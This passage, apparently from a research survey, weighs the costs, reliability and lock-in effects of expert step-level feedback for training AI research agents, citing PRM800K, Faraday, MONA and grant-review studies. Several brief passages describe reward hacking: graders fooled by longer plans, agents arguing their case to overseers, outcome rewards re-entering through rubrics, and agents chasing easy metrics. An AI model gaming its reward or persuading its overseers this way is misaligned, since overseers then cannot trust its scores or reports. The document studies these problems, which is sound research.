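The largest gap is the projects that never became papers. ResearchTrails covers only published work with usable histories, about 4% of the papers it started from. It wouldn't include the careful agent's filtering project, because the rule failed and there was nothing to publish. Suppose that 100 teams each test a filtering rule, that a fifth of the rules work, and that half of the teams run a random filter as a control. The 50 teams with the control publish only if their rule beats it, which gives 10 papers. The other 50 teams all see a gain from their rule, whether or not it works, and all publish. The record then holds 60 projects, of which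 only 10 include the control. A model that imitated this record perfectly would run the control about 17% of the time, although half of the teams ran it.

Adding more published projects wouldn't correct this selection bias, because the selection happens before anyone collects the data. A laboratory could avoid it by logging all its projects from the first day and keeping the logs of those it drops.

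## What expert labels cost and how far experts agree

Even if a laboratory logged every project, including the ones it dropped, experts in the field would still have to judge which of the recorded decisions were good, and their time is expensive.

### The price of a label

The best-known set of step labels is PRM800K, the mathematics dataset that Lightman and colleagues used to train their process reward model. Labellers judged 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions, about 11 steps per solution. To be hired, they had to match a set of reference labels at least 75% of the time. Lightman and colleagues trained on about 800,000 of the labels. They excluded the other quarter or so because the labels served as quality checks or the labeller couldn't complete the task.

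If each label took 30 seconds and labelling cost $30 an hour (both invented figures), the whole set would have taken about 9,000 hours and cost about $270,000. Each label takes little time in mathematics because someone who has never seen the problem can check a line of algebra. OpenAI said in its announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that it didn't know how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

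Research takes longer to judge because the grader has to understand the project first. Falck and colleagues, who trained the agent Faraday to replicate published figures, hired 20 researchers to rank attempts by Faraday and other agents from best to worst. All of them had a PhD or were working on one. For each task they got the paper, the missing figure, and every agent's transcript, code and plots. They had to explain what effect the figure shows, suggest a sound way to reproduce it and justify their ranking. Each earned £150 per task, plus £125 after the fifth task and another £125 after the eighth. The 117 rankings cost £17,550 before bonuses and at most about £21,000 with them.

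In 76 of the rankings the researcher compared six attempts, and in the other 41 they compared three. Grading one attempt cost £25 to £50, excluding bonuses.

Each update in Faraday's training used 80 attempts. Human grading would have cost an estimated £2,000 to £4,000 per update, or £1.3 million to £2.6 million for all 659 updates, based on the study's pay and one grader per attempt. Falck and colleagues avoided this cost by using an LLM judge for the training rewards. Ranking all 52,720 attempts six at a time would also have taken about 8,800 sessions, or 440 for each of the 20 researchers.

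None of this includes labels for single decisions. The median project in Gong and colleagues' ResearchTrails dataset has 15 decisions. If every Faraday attempt had that many, there would be about 790,000 to label, nearly as many as the usable labels in PRM800K. Suppose that a researcher who has already read an attempt in order to rank it needs another five minutes per decision, and that their time costs £60 an hour:

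| What the researcher does | Cost per attempt | Cost for all 659 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the finished attempts | £25–50 | £1.3–2.6 million |
| Also labels three decisions in each | £40–65 | £2.1–3.4 million |
| Also labels all 15 decisions in each | £100–125 | £5.3–6.6 million |

Fifteen decisions is probably too many for a one-hour replication. The ResearchTrails projects ran for at least a month and had between 5 and 205 decisions.

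In this estimate, reading a project costs much more than judging one decision. Three labels cost £40 to £65 if they come from one project and £90 to £165 if they come from three. Asking for several labels per project saves money, but the labels then cover fewer kinds of situations.

Whether experts are expensive also depends on what the experiments cost. Running all the proposals in Lin and colleagues' hypothetical training set-up would have cost more than $16 million. At the prices above, having an expert read one research situation and label its eight proposals would cost £65 to £90, or £208,000 to £288,000 for all 3,200 situations. That is a small fraction of the machine cost, though the labelling would take one researcher two to three years of full-time work.

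For Faraday, by contrast, GPU time costs far less than human graders. Each update uses eighty one-hour attempts on a seventh of a GPU, or about 11 GPU-hours. At the roughly $14 per GPU-hour that Lin and colleagues' estimate implies, that costs about $160, not counting the coding agent, compared with thousands of pounds for human graders. So expert labels make the most financial sense when each experiment is long and costly, which is also when a developer can afford the fewest finished projects.

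### How far researchers agree on finished work

Paying for a label only helps if the label is reliable. Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Six attempts make 15 pairs. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which gives the last column here:

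| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and researchers | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and researchers | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the simpler judge | 0.46 | 73% |

The rubric judge is the one that supplied Faraday's rewards, and the simpler judge had no task-specific rubrics.

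These numbers come from the ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. Falck and colleagues chose them because tasks on which the judges agree can't show which one is closer to human judgment. Agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. Even on these ten tasks, the evidence that the rubric judge is better is weak. When the two judges ranked a pair in opposite orders, the researchers sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109).

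Disagreement among the researchers also limits how well any judge can match them. If every pair has a right order and each researcher finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the tau between two researchers is $(2p-1)^2$. A tau of 0.30 then means $p$ is about 77%, slightly better than the 70% assumed in the earlier calculation of how many labels settle a recurring decision. A perfect judge would have a tau of only $2p-1$, or 0.55, with a single researcher. The rubric judge's tau of 0.19 corresponds to finding the right order 67% of the time.

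The model is crude, since some pairs are much closer than others. But it suggests that one researcher grades these tasks better than the rubric judge does, and that the judge's score of 0.19 is not as bad as it looks. By the same model, a majority vote of three researchers would be right about 87% of the time, and would raise the grading bill for Faraday's training to between £4 million and £8 million.

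The other 41 rankings tested whether researchers agree with the rubric judge when it strongly prefers Faraday. In each case, the judge had scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than both Claude's and GPT-5.5's. The researchers preferred Faraday to Claude in 80% of these rankings and to GPT-5.5 in 88%. They ranked it above both in 71%, compared with 33% expected by chance. This supports the judge's confident verdicts, but as Falck and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that people prefer Faraday on average.

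### How far editors agree on ideas

Experts judging a research idea have no result to look at, whereas researchers ranking replications can see the original figure. The best test of how well experts judge ideas comes from another field. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) gave 120 short research pitches to 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals. Each pitch came from a published article but included only the research question and theoretical framing. The editors sorted the pitches into four tiers, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that published the article.

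On average the editors were right 36.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Majority voting raised this to 41.6%, counting only the 89 pitches with a clear winner. A panel of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers reached 40.8% by majority vote on 103 pitches. The editors' career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict their accuracy.

The test scores editors against past publication decisions, which Gong, Li and Zhou call a proxy for the true quality of the work. Journals judge the whole paper, so a plain question with excellent data can end up in a top journal, and an editor who rated that question as fair would be marked wrong, perhaps unfairly. The 41.6% therefore shows that experts can predict little from a pitch alone about where the paper will end up, but it doesn't show that editors are bad judges of ideas.

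The editors' agreement with each other doesn't depend on the answer key. A common measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The editors' kappa was 0.047. If they used the four tiers equally often, this means two editors agreed on about 28.5% of pitches, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was higher, at 0.307. So the editors shared a rough sense of which pitches were better, but they drew the lines between tiers in different places. This is a reason to ask experts for comparisons instead of grades.

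Researchers can also train a model on the same publication record. Gong, Li and Zhou fine-tuned small language models on 4,479 management pitches labelled with their journals' tiers, and the best one predicted the correct tier for 59.2% of the test pitches. Such predictions are useful for sorting submissions, but they don't show which ideas are true or important.

Agreement also depends on the type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of agents that answer questions by searching. When a stronger model checked these labels, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Both labellers were models, and people might agree more. But the pattern fits the other evidence, because choosing the next experiment is more like judging a search or a piece of reasoning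 than like checking an answer.

### Labelling only the most informative cases

Because labels are expensive and noisy, several groups have tried to get more out of each one. Lightman and colleagues did this by choosing which solutions to label. For about 5% of PRM800K, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, which produced a lot of repetition. According to *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of how to check models' answers, the other 95% came from generating many solutions to each problem, ranking them with the current process reward model, and showing labellers the wrong solutions that ranked highest.

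A wrong solution that the reward model rates highly shows where the model fails, so labelling it teaches the model more than labelling a mistake it already catches. In small-scale tests, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

The method needs a way to identify wrong solutions before paying people to read them. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. A developer of research agents has no answer key, so the closest substitute is to look for decisions that the reward model rated highly in projects that failed. This would put the careful agent's filtering project near the top of the list for expert review, even though nothing is wrong with it. Selection also means that experts mostly see work the current reward model rates highly, so they rarely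 get to correct the model when it underrates a good proposal.

### Extracting rubrics from papers

Published papers contain a lot of expert judgement that can be reused without paying for it again. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) turned this judgement into rewards for writing research plans. A language model produced up to three extractions from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, each consisting of a research goal and a list of features that a good plan must have. A second model picked the best extraction for each paper and cut its list to ten items.

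Goel and colleagues used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model (with 3 billion active at a time) to write plans for these goals without seeing the rubrics. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against the rubrics. It counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and a well-justified rationale. The reward was mainly the share of items satisfied. The grader is no more capable than the model it grades, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one. Longer plans tended to satisfy more items, so they had to set a length limit.

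Experts worked only on the final evaluation, which took 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. At the £60 an hour assumed earlier, that evaluation would cost £13,500, a tiny fraction of the price of grading every attempt.

A rubric extracted from a paper can only contain what the paper's researchers chose to do and write down. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the goal is a system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models. Some rubric items restate parts of the goal, such as full automation. Another requires the system to decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. Other stopping rules are also reasonable, so a plan that uses one of them might lose the mark.

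Like code histories, the method also misses projects that failed and never became papers. An expert who had seen a similar idea fail against a random filter could ask for one as a control, but a rubric can include that control only if the paper mentions it. Goel and colleagues also leave the person who sets the goal to judge whether it is worth pursuing.

### Learning from written feedback

An expert's written comments explain what was wrong with a plan, which a score alone does not. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such comments to train a grader that stands in for the expert. One of their two tasks is close to a research decision. The model was given a proposal for an AI alignment project and had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The proposals came from earlier participants in two research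 training programmes.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert writes detailed feedback on a sample of the model's plans.
2. A weaker grading model learns from this feedback.
3. The plan-writing model trains against the weaker grader.
4. After a few hundred updates, the expert comments on fresh plans, the grader learns from the comments, and training continues.

Without the last step, the grader's scores keep rising after the expert's opinion of the plans has started to fall.

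Ye and Benton first let the expert score every plan, which took on the order of 100,000 scores and raised the model's rating by 18 points. They then measured how much of this gain cheaper methods recovered when training Claude Haiku 4.5:

| How the plans were graded | Share of the gain recovered | Expert feedback used |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every plan | 100%, by definition | About 100,000 plans |
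| Weaker grader with the expert's instructions | 39% | Only checks on when to stop |
| Weaker grader with a rubric drawn from feedback | About 35% | 30 times less |
| Weaker grader trained on written feedback | 100% | 10 times less |

The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. In the other task, where a smaller model wrote short stories, graders that learned only from the comments did as well as graders that also saw the scores. A grader that learned only from the scores stopped being useful within 200 updates each time, even after retraining. This suggests that a few sentences of explanation are worth the extra minutes when an expert labels a research decision.

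Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative plans for feedback, picking those on which the grader's own scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method beat random selection, whereas targeted selection did in Lightman and colleagues' tests. This may be because Ye and Benton put only five to ten of the selected examples in the grader's instructions, while Lightman and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of labels.

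The major limitation is that the "expert" was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Human experts tire, and the researchers in Faraday's study often disagreed, so a grader trained on several people's comments would learn from conflicting advice. Ten times less feedback still means about 10,000 plans. If a person needed half an hour to read and comment on each one, at £60 an hour, that would cost £300,000. The weaker grader can also pass on only the parts of the feedback that it is capable of learning. If an expert objects to an experiment because of a subtle point about how models train, the grader may learn to give low scores to the topic.

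### A few comparisons on top of a general model

The other methods aim for one standard of good research, but researchers have different tastes. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general model of research preferences and adapts it to one person using only 15 comparisons.

A language model first scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. For proposals $A$ and $B$, let $x$ be the list of differences between their scores. The general model prefers $A$ if

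$$w_{\text{pop}} \cdot x + \text{adjustments} > 0$$

where $w_{\text{pop}}$ holds the weight of each criterion and the adjustments are rules for special cases. To adapt the model to a researcher, the system changes the weights slightly to fit their 15 choices and adds a personal rule if it predicts their choices better.

For example, suppose $A$ scores one point higher than $B$ on novelty and one point lower on generality. With weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.3 for generality, the weighted difference is +0.2 and the model picks $A$. If a researcher's choices shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.5, the difference is −0.2 and the model picks $B$.

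The researchers tested this on seven specialists in quantum algorithms, each of whom made ten further choices. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right whichever proposal came first, and the score gave more weight to choices the specialist felt sure about. The adapted model scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best competing method and 0.479 for a language model given the 15 comparisons in its prompt.

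But the general model alone had already scored 0.680. With only 70 test choices, the gain from the personal comparisons amounts to about one choice. In a separate run with a smaller language model, the score rose more, from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 with 15, though it peaked at 0.648 after 13. Some specialists made opposite choices on the same pairs, so there were individual preferences to learn, but 15 comparisons may be too few to learn them.

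A comparison takes a researcher a few minutes, so this method uses the least expert time of the four, but it drops the expert's reasons. It can represent a preference only through the six criteria and the rules built on them, and the criteria don't include reasons such as "this control would separate the two explanations". Most of the judgement comes from the general model, and its reference answers came from a panel of language models that could see evidence from after the proposal, such as how the research turned out. When Fan, Wang and colleagues replaced the general model with three existing ones and kept the same 15 comparisons, the score fell to between 0.583 and 0.667. The choice of general model therefore affected the score more than the specialists' input did.

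## Whether step-level feedback locks in current methods

Rubrics, written comments and personal comparisons all teach an agent what researchers approve of today. Researchers have been wrong about good methods before, so it matters whether an agent trained this way could find a method its judges would have rejected.

### How approval could shut out better methods

Experts approve a proposal when they can see how it would help. Training makes approved proposals more likely and rejected ones less likely. Once the agent stops proposing the rejected experiments, nobody runs them, so no result can show that the experts were wrong. If agents come to run most of the experiments in a field, the next generation of experts will learn from a record of experiments shaped by these approvals.

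At step 5 of the filtering project, for example, the agent is trying to find out why removing data helps. Suppose the last files in the training set are poor, a model retains best what it trains on last, and deleting documents at random helps because it removes some of that poor data. One training run on all the data in reverse order would reveal this. But experts who assume that order doesn't matter would see no point in the run and might grade it 0.1. If the group's average grade is 0.5, the proposal has an advantage of −0.4, and the agent becomes less likely to propose similar runs.

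The best-known move of this kind is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues use the move to illustrate a limit of their own method, MONA, which replaces later rewards with an overseer's forecast. They say such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Agents trained with MONA won't learn strategies that overseers can't follow, whether harmful or excellent.

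Go is an unusually favourable case for training on results because its rules define exactly who has won. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy may be a discovery, or it may have taken the system into unfamiliar territory where the reward no longer measures what people want. They don't think people can always tell which. AlphaGo could also play against itself as often as its developers liked, whereas a laboratory that trained on results would have to run the reverse-order experiment, or something like it, often enough for its benefit to show in the results. So training on approval instead of results loses the most where results are both trustworthy and easy to produce in large numbers, which describes Go much better than most research.

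### Copying, matching and approval

Some kinds of step-level feedback constrain methods more tightly than others. Here are three proposals for step 5, with invented numbers. The researcher in the recorded project chose to delete different amounts of data.

| Proposal | Chance of finding the reason | Effect of copying the record | Similarity to the record (0–4) | Expert approval (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
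| Delete 10%, 20% and 40% of the documents | 30% | More likely | 4 | 0.5 |
| Delete 20%, but hold fixed how often the model reads each document | 60% | Less likely | 2 | 0.9 |
| Train on everything in reverse order | 80% | Less likely | 1 | 0.1 |

Imitation ties an agent most closely to current methods. An agent that imitates many researchers picks up some variety, but it makes each choice only as often as they did. If 1% of researchers would have held the number of readings fixed, a perfect imitator does so 1% of the time, however good that test is.

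A similarity reward, like the one used with the ResearchTrails histories, lets the agent try things nobody demonstrated, but it penalizes a proposal for differing from the researcher's even when the proposal is better.

Approval has no recorded answer to match. The expert only has to recognise that the fixed-reading test is better than the one they would have run, which is easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $V_\pi(o)$ be the average final score if an expert with policy $\pi$ finished the project from situation $o$, and let the approval of an action be the expected value of $V_\pi$ in the situation $o'$ that it leads to. The agent then chooses

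$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(o) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(o,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(o')] \big)$$

The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so the agent never picks anything worse by this measure. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy improvement theorem, then gives

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(o) \ge V_\pi(o)$$

in every situation. Perfect imitation would only equal the expert, whereas approval has no built-in ceiling at the level of the person giving it.

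The theorem depends on accurate forecasts, and the experts in the example badly misjudge the reverse-order run. But even a perfect forecast of $V_\pi$ can give the run a low grade, because $V_\pi$ assumes that the expert finishes the project. If the run gives a strange score and the expert wouldn't know what to try next, the run is worth little to a project that the expert finishes. Like Move 37, a move that pays off only through follow-ups the expert wouldn't make would get a low grade.

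### How grant reviewers treat new ideas

In grant review, experts already approve research before anyone does it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a grant competition for research on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals, each from a single applicant and in a standard format. The evaluators were 142 researchers from the school, some in the field and some outside it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. This produced 2,130 scores.

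Mildly novel proposals scored higher than those with nothing new, but the most novel ones scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues think the evaluators misjudged ideas from outside the established way of thinking.

This is fairly direct evidence for the lock-in argument, because similar people would be grading an agent's proposals. It also suggests that an agent trained on these scores would learn to make its proposals slightly original, but no more than that.

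However, the experiment couldn't assign novelty at random. The researchers used statistical controls instead, and they say they can't rule out that highly novel work turns out worse on average. Nobody could check this, because a proposal's true quality is hard to establish even after the work is done.

If novel work is worse on average, a reviewer is right to mark it down, but following that reviewer may still be a mistake. Suppose a conventional project has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 1, and a novel one has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 10. The conventional project is worth 0.6 on average and the novel one 0.5. Yet a funder who backs 20 independent novel projects has a 64% chance of at least one result worth 10, while a funder who backs 20 conventional ones has no chance of one. Ordinary training on results also maximises the average, so it would drop the novel projects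 too.

The experiment randomly varied how far a proposal lay from the evaluator's own expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Across the group, distance accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale, where the standard deviation of scores was 1.7 after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that close experts notice more faults. A simulated ranking that relied on the closest evaluators moved proposals by more than 30 places on average. The evidence also suggested that the experts' ranking was more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, particularly among the best proposals. So a developer can't fix the problem by hiring outsiders, who score more generously but are worse at telling good ideas apart. Pooling many opinions wouldn't help much either, because evaluators share the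 bias against highly novel work.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

The other evidence from human science concerns how long funders wait before they judge the work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives selected life scientists long-term, open-ended support and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically last three to five years, have more specific aims, and end at once if the NIH doesn't renew them. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared the careers of scientists on the two kinds of funding.

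According to MIT News, the researchers identified 73 scientists whom HHMI began to support between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work through 2006. The comparison groups were 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects. The researchers weighted the groups to resemble each other, then compared how each group's output changed over time. They counted papers among the most cited 5% and 1% in their fields and checked how often scientists began using new keywords.

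The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their changes of direction suggest the programme led them to explore new lines of research. But the study was not randomised, and HHMI picks people it expects to do well. Weighting can only correct for differences the researchers could measure. The science blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". It also notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself says it isn't clear how well the model would scale.

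The study does not clearly favour either step-level feedback or outcome rewards for training. It supports forgiving failures along the way, which a step-level judge can do. But it also supports waiting for results instead of checking progress against a plan, and waiting is closer to an outcome reward with a long horizon. An NIH grant also mixes the two, since a panel approves the aims in advance and renewal depends on what the scientist has produced.

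People also respond to incentives differently from models in training. A scientist on a short grant can set a risky idea aside until funding allows it. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which authors abandoned between a third and a half of rejected proposals, so many proposals survived rejection. A training update that discourages risky ideas changes the model itself, so it affects every copy. However, a developer can restore an earlier version of the model or train several copies under different judges, which is impossible with a scientist. Reviewers' behaviour is therefore a better guide to what expert labels will contain than scientists' behaviour is to how training on those labels will change a model.

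### Loosening the constraint

Experts can grade the reasoning and the test without grading the topic. Suppose the agent justifies the reverse-order run by saying that a model may keep most of what it reads last. An expert who thinks this has a 5% chance of being true can still see that the run would test it and would use no more resources than any other run. Under the earlier rubric for the next experiment, which grades whether a run separates the remaining explanations with a reasonable use of resources, the grade might rise from 0.1 to 0.7.

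This works only if the agent can explain its reason, and a system may learn to favour good moves without being able to say why. An expert who is open to unusual ideas is also easier to persuade of bad ones, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer grades it makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

Developers can also reward informative failures. If the expert gives an idea a probability $p$ of being right, a decisive test of it yields on average

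$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The reward doesn't depend on whether the idea works, so a failure costs the agent nothing. This would help with the reward models that Qiu and colleagues tested, which marked down useful exploration. But a test of the 5% idea is worth only 0.29 bits, while a test of an even bet is worth 1 bit. Long shots still earn less than a third of the credit. An agent could also collect a full bit each time by testing trivial questions that could go either way, so the expert has to judge how much the answer would matter as well.

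Using several judges with different tastes helps only if the developer doesn't average their scores. If two judges grade the reverse-order run 0.1 and one grades it 0.9, the average is 0.37 and the run loses to an ordinary proposal. The developer can instead let each judge control part of the budget or train a separate copy of the agent. If each of ten judges independently has a 10% chance of seeing the point of an odd idea, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But if each also has a 5% chance of falling for a worthless proposal, the chance that at least one does is 40%.

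The judges also have to actually differ from one another. In *FutureSim* (2026), three identical DeepSeek agents made forecasts about world events at the same time. They were told that the scoring favoured informative predictions that differed from the crowd's. Their forecasts moved towards the group's combined forecast anyway, while the forecasts of agents running alone drifted apart. This is a reason to doubt that several copies of one LLM judge would have different tastes, though forecasting isn't research and the agents were only told about the score, not trained on it.

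The laboratory can also update its standards as results come in by spending a little of its budget on proposals that the experts rejected. If 1 in 100 rejected proposals is valuable, running 50 of them gives a 39% chance of finding at least one, and the experts can then revise the rubric.

The drawback of updating the rubric based on results is that outcomes re-enter the signal, which brought reward hacking back in MONA's loan experiment. For example, if filtering rules that favour documents resembling the benchmark succeed 20 times, the experts may add this kind of rule to the rubric, and agents then earn approval for a trick that nobody has understood. Scores still affect behaviour this way, though more slowly than in ordinary reinforcement learning, since a rubric might change a few times a year and people read every change.

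A laboratory can limit the damage by changing the rubric only after independent reruns on new data, and only when someone can explain why the odd proposal worked. Requiring an explanation brings back some of the lock-in. If the reverse-order run keeps helping and nobody knows why, the laboratory must either approve something it doesn't understand or keep rejecting something that works.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a way to set this trade-off with a number. Instead of cutting off all later rewards, the developer counts the environment's rewards up to $M$ steps ahead and uses approval for everything beyond them:

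$$\pi(o_t) = \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r^I(o_j,a_j) + r^A(o_{t+M+1},a_{t+M+1})\Big]$$

A surprising experiment that succeeds within $M$ steps can then earn its reward whatever the experts thought of it, but so can a reward hack that fits into $M$ steps. A longer horizon usually raises the score, as it did in the paper's grid environment, but not always. In a small constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

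### Lock-in from results

Ought argued that developers find it hard to leave either approach once they have built around it, but that this lock-in "applies much more to outcome-based systems". A developer can start with steps that people understand and later tune the system for one metric. Once that tuning has left the parts without separate meanings, going back would mean giving up performance.

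Ought thinks a process-based system could also keep itself in place. If one part of the system proposed a change that raised the metric but made the system harder to understand, another part that checks proposals would reject it. But Ought concedes that this lock-in is weaker. It works only within a single system, and only if there is a fairly clear line between parts that have a role of their own and parts that don't. Ought also said that in 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcome metrics than for collecting feedback on process, and tended to prefer training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

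These claims are about how people build AI systems, not about which research methods an agent will use, but they carry over in one respect. A laboratory that grades by a rubric can find the line that penalises the reverse-order run, delete it and retrain. When outcome training has left a preference in a model's weights, there is no line to delete, and the laboratory may not know that the preference exists.

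A fixed metric can also narrow what agents work on. After Si and colleagues trained a model on executed ideas, it mostly proposed the same two safe changes. Developers now often include such metrics in the environments they build for research agents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a simulated research lab that generates data. Ten agents share each simulated world, and on one of its boards the current best result on each task earns a leaderboard point. The lab also has a list of about 1,500 open problems and a conference that accepts papers, so agents can pursue other goals.

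### Agents without a leaderboard

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung studied what agents do when nobody gives them a metric. In their environment, Station, six agents from three companies choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three recent conference papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 smaller discoveries and counted how many the agents made on their own.

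Station recovered 62.7% of them on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, a system in which one agent delegates to others, recovered 15.4%, and versions of the automated research system AI Scientist-v2 recovered 14.4% to 20.6%. Du and Chung don't credit Station's higher recovery rate to its decentralised design, because the systems also differed in their models and workflows.

Station's agents did worst on a question about how recurrent neural networks represent time, where they recovered 41.9%. The original paper explains how these networks hold on to information and then forget it, but the agents often worked on improving the networks' memory performance instead. Nobody had given them a score to raise, but memory performance is easy to measure, and Du and Chung think the clear feedback attracted them. They call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. Their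 paper doesn't attribute this behavior to outcome training, but it shows that removing the leaderboard isn't enough to stop agents from pursuing a measurable score.

Du and Chung tried to counter this with two mechanisms. A Supervisor agent approves the other agents' proposals and holds them to their chosen direction for at least 60 of 300 rounds. It may not suggest directions and is told to approve most first proposals, so it judges commitment and leaves the topic to the agent. Every 50 rounds, each agent also has to review its own work as if it were an outside human expert. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms at once, recovery on a question about planning in game-playing agents fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67.0 rounds to 55.5. The separate effect of each mechanism is unknown. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that oversight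 of the process must narrow research, since here it kept agents on hard questions for longer.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether agents have distinct tastes. One of the self-review prompts asks whether the agent has a research taste of its own or simply follows trends such as leaderboard performance, but Du and Chung didn't measure the answers. They also asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they dwelt on minor details. That judgment may well be right, but it comes from one person who is very close to the topic, and Boudreau and colleagues found that close experts score more harshly.

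Like a similarity reward, counting rediscoveries gives an agent no credit for finding something the paper missed. Du and Chung acknowledge this, and they also gave the agents two questions with no paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through unrelated data like lists of numbers. The transfer can fail when the add-on that developers train to adapt the second model is large. The agents found that training the add-on only in the model's early layers restored the transfer. When Du and Chung repeated the test, the second model's preference for cats was 30.2% with this change and 4.4% without it, and the method also worked for four other animals. As far as they know, nobody had reported this fix before, so a score based on existing papers would have given the agents no credit for it.
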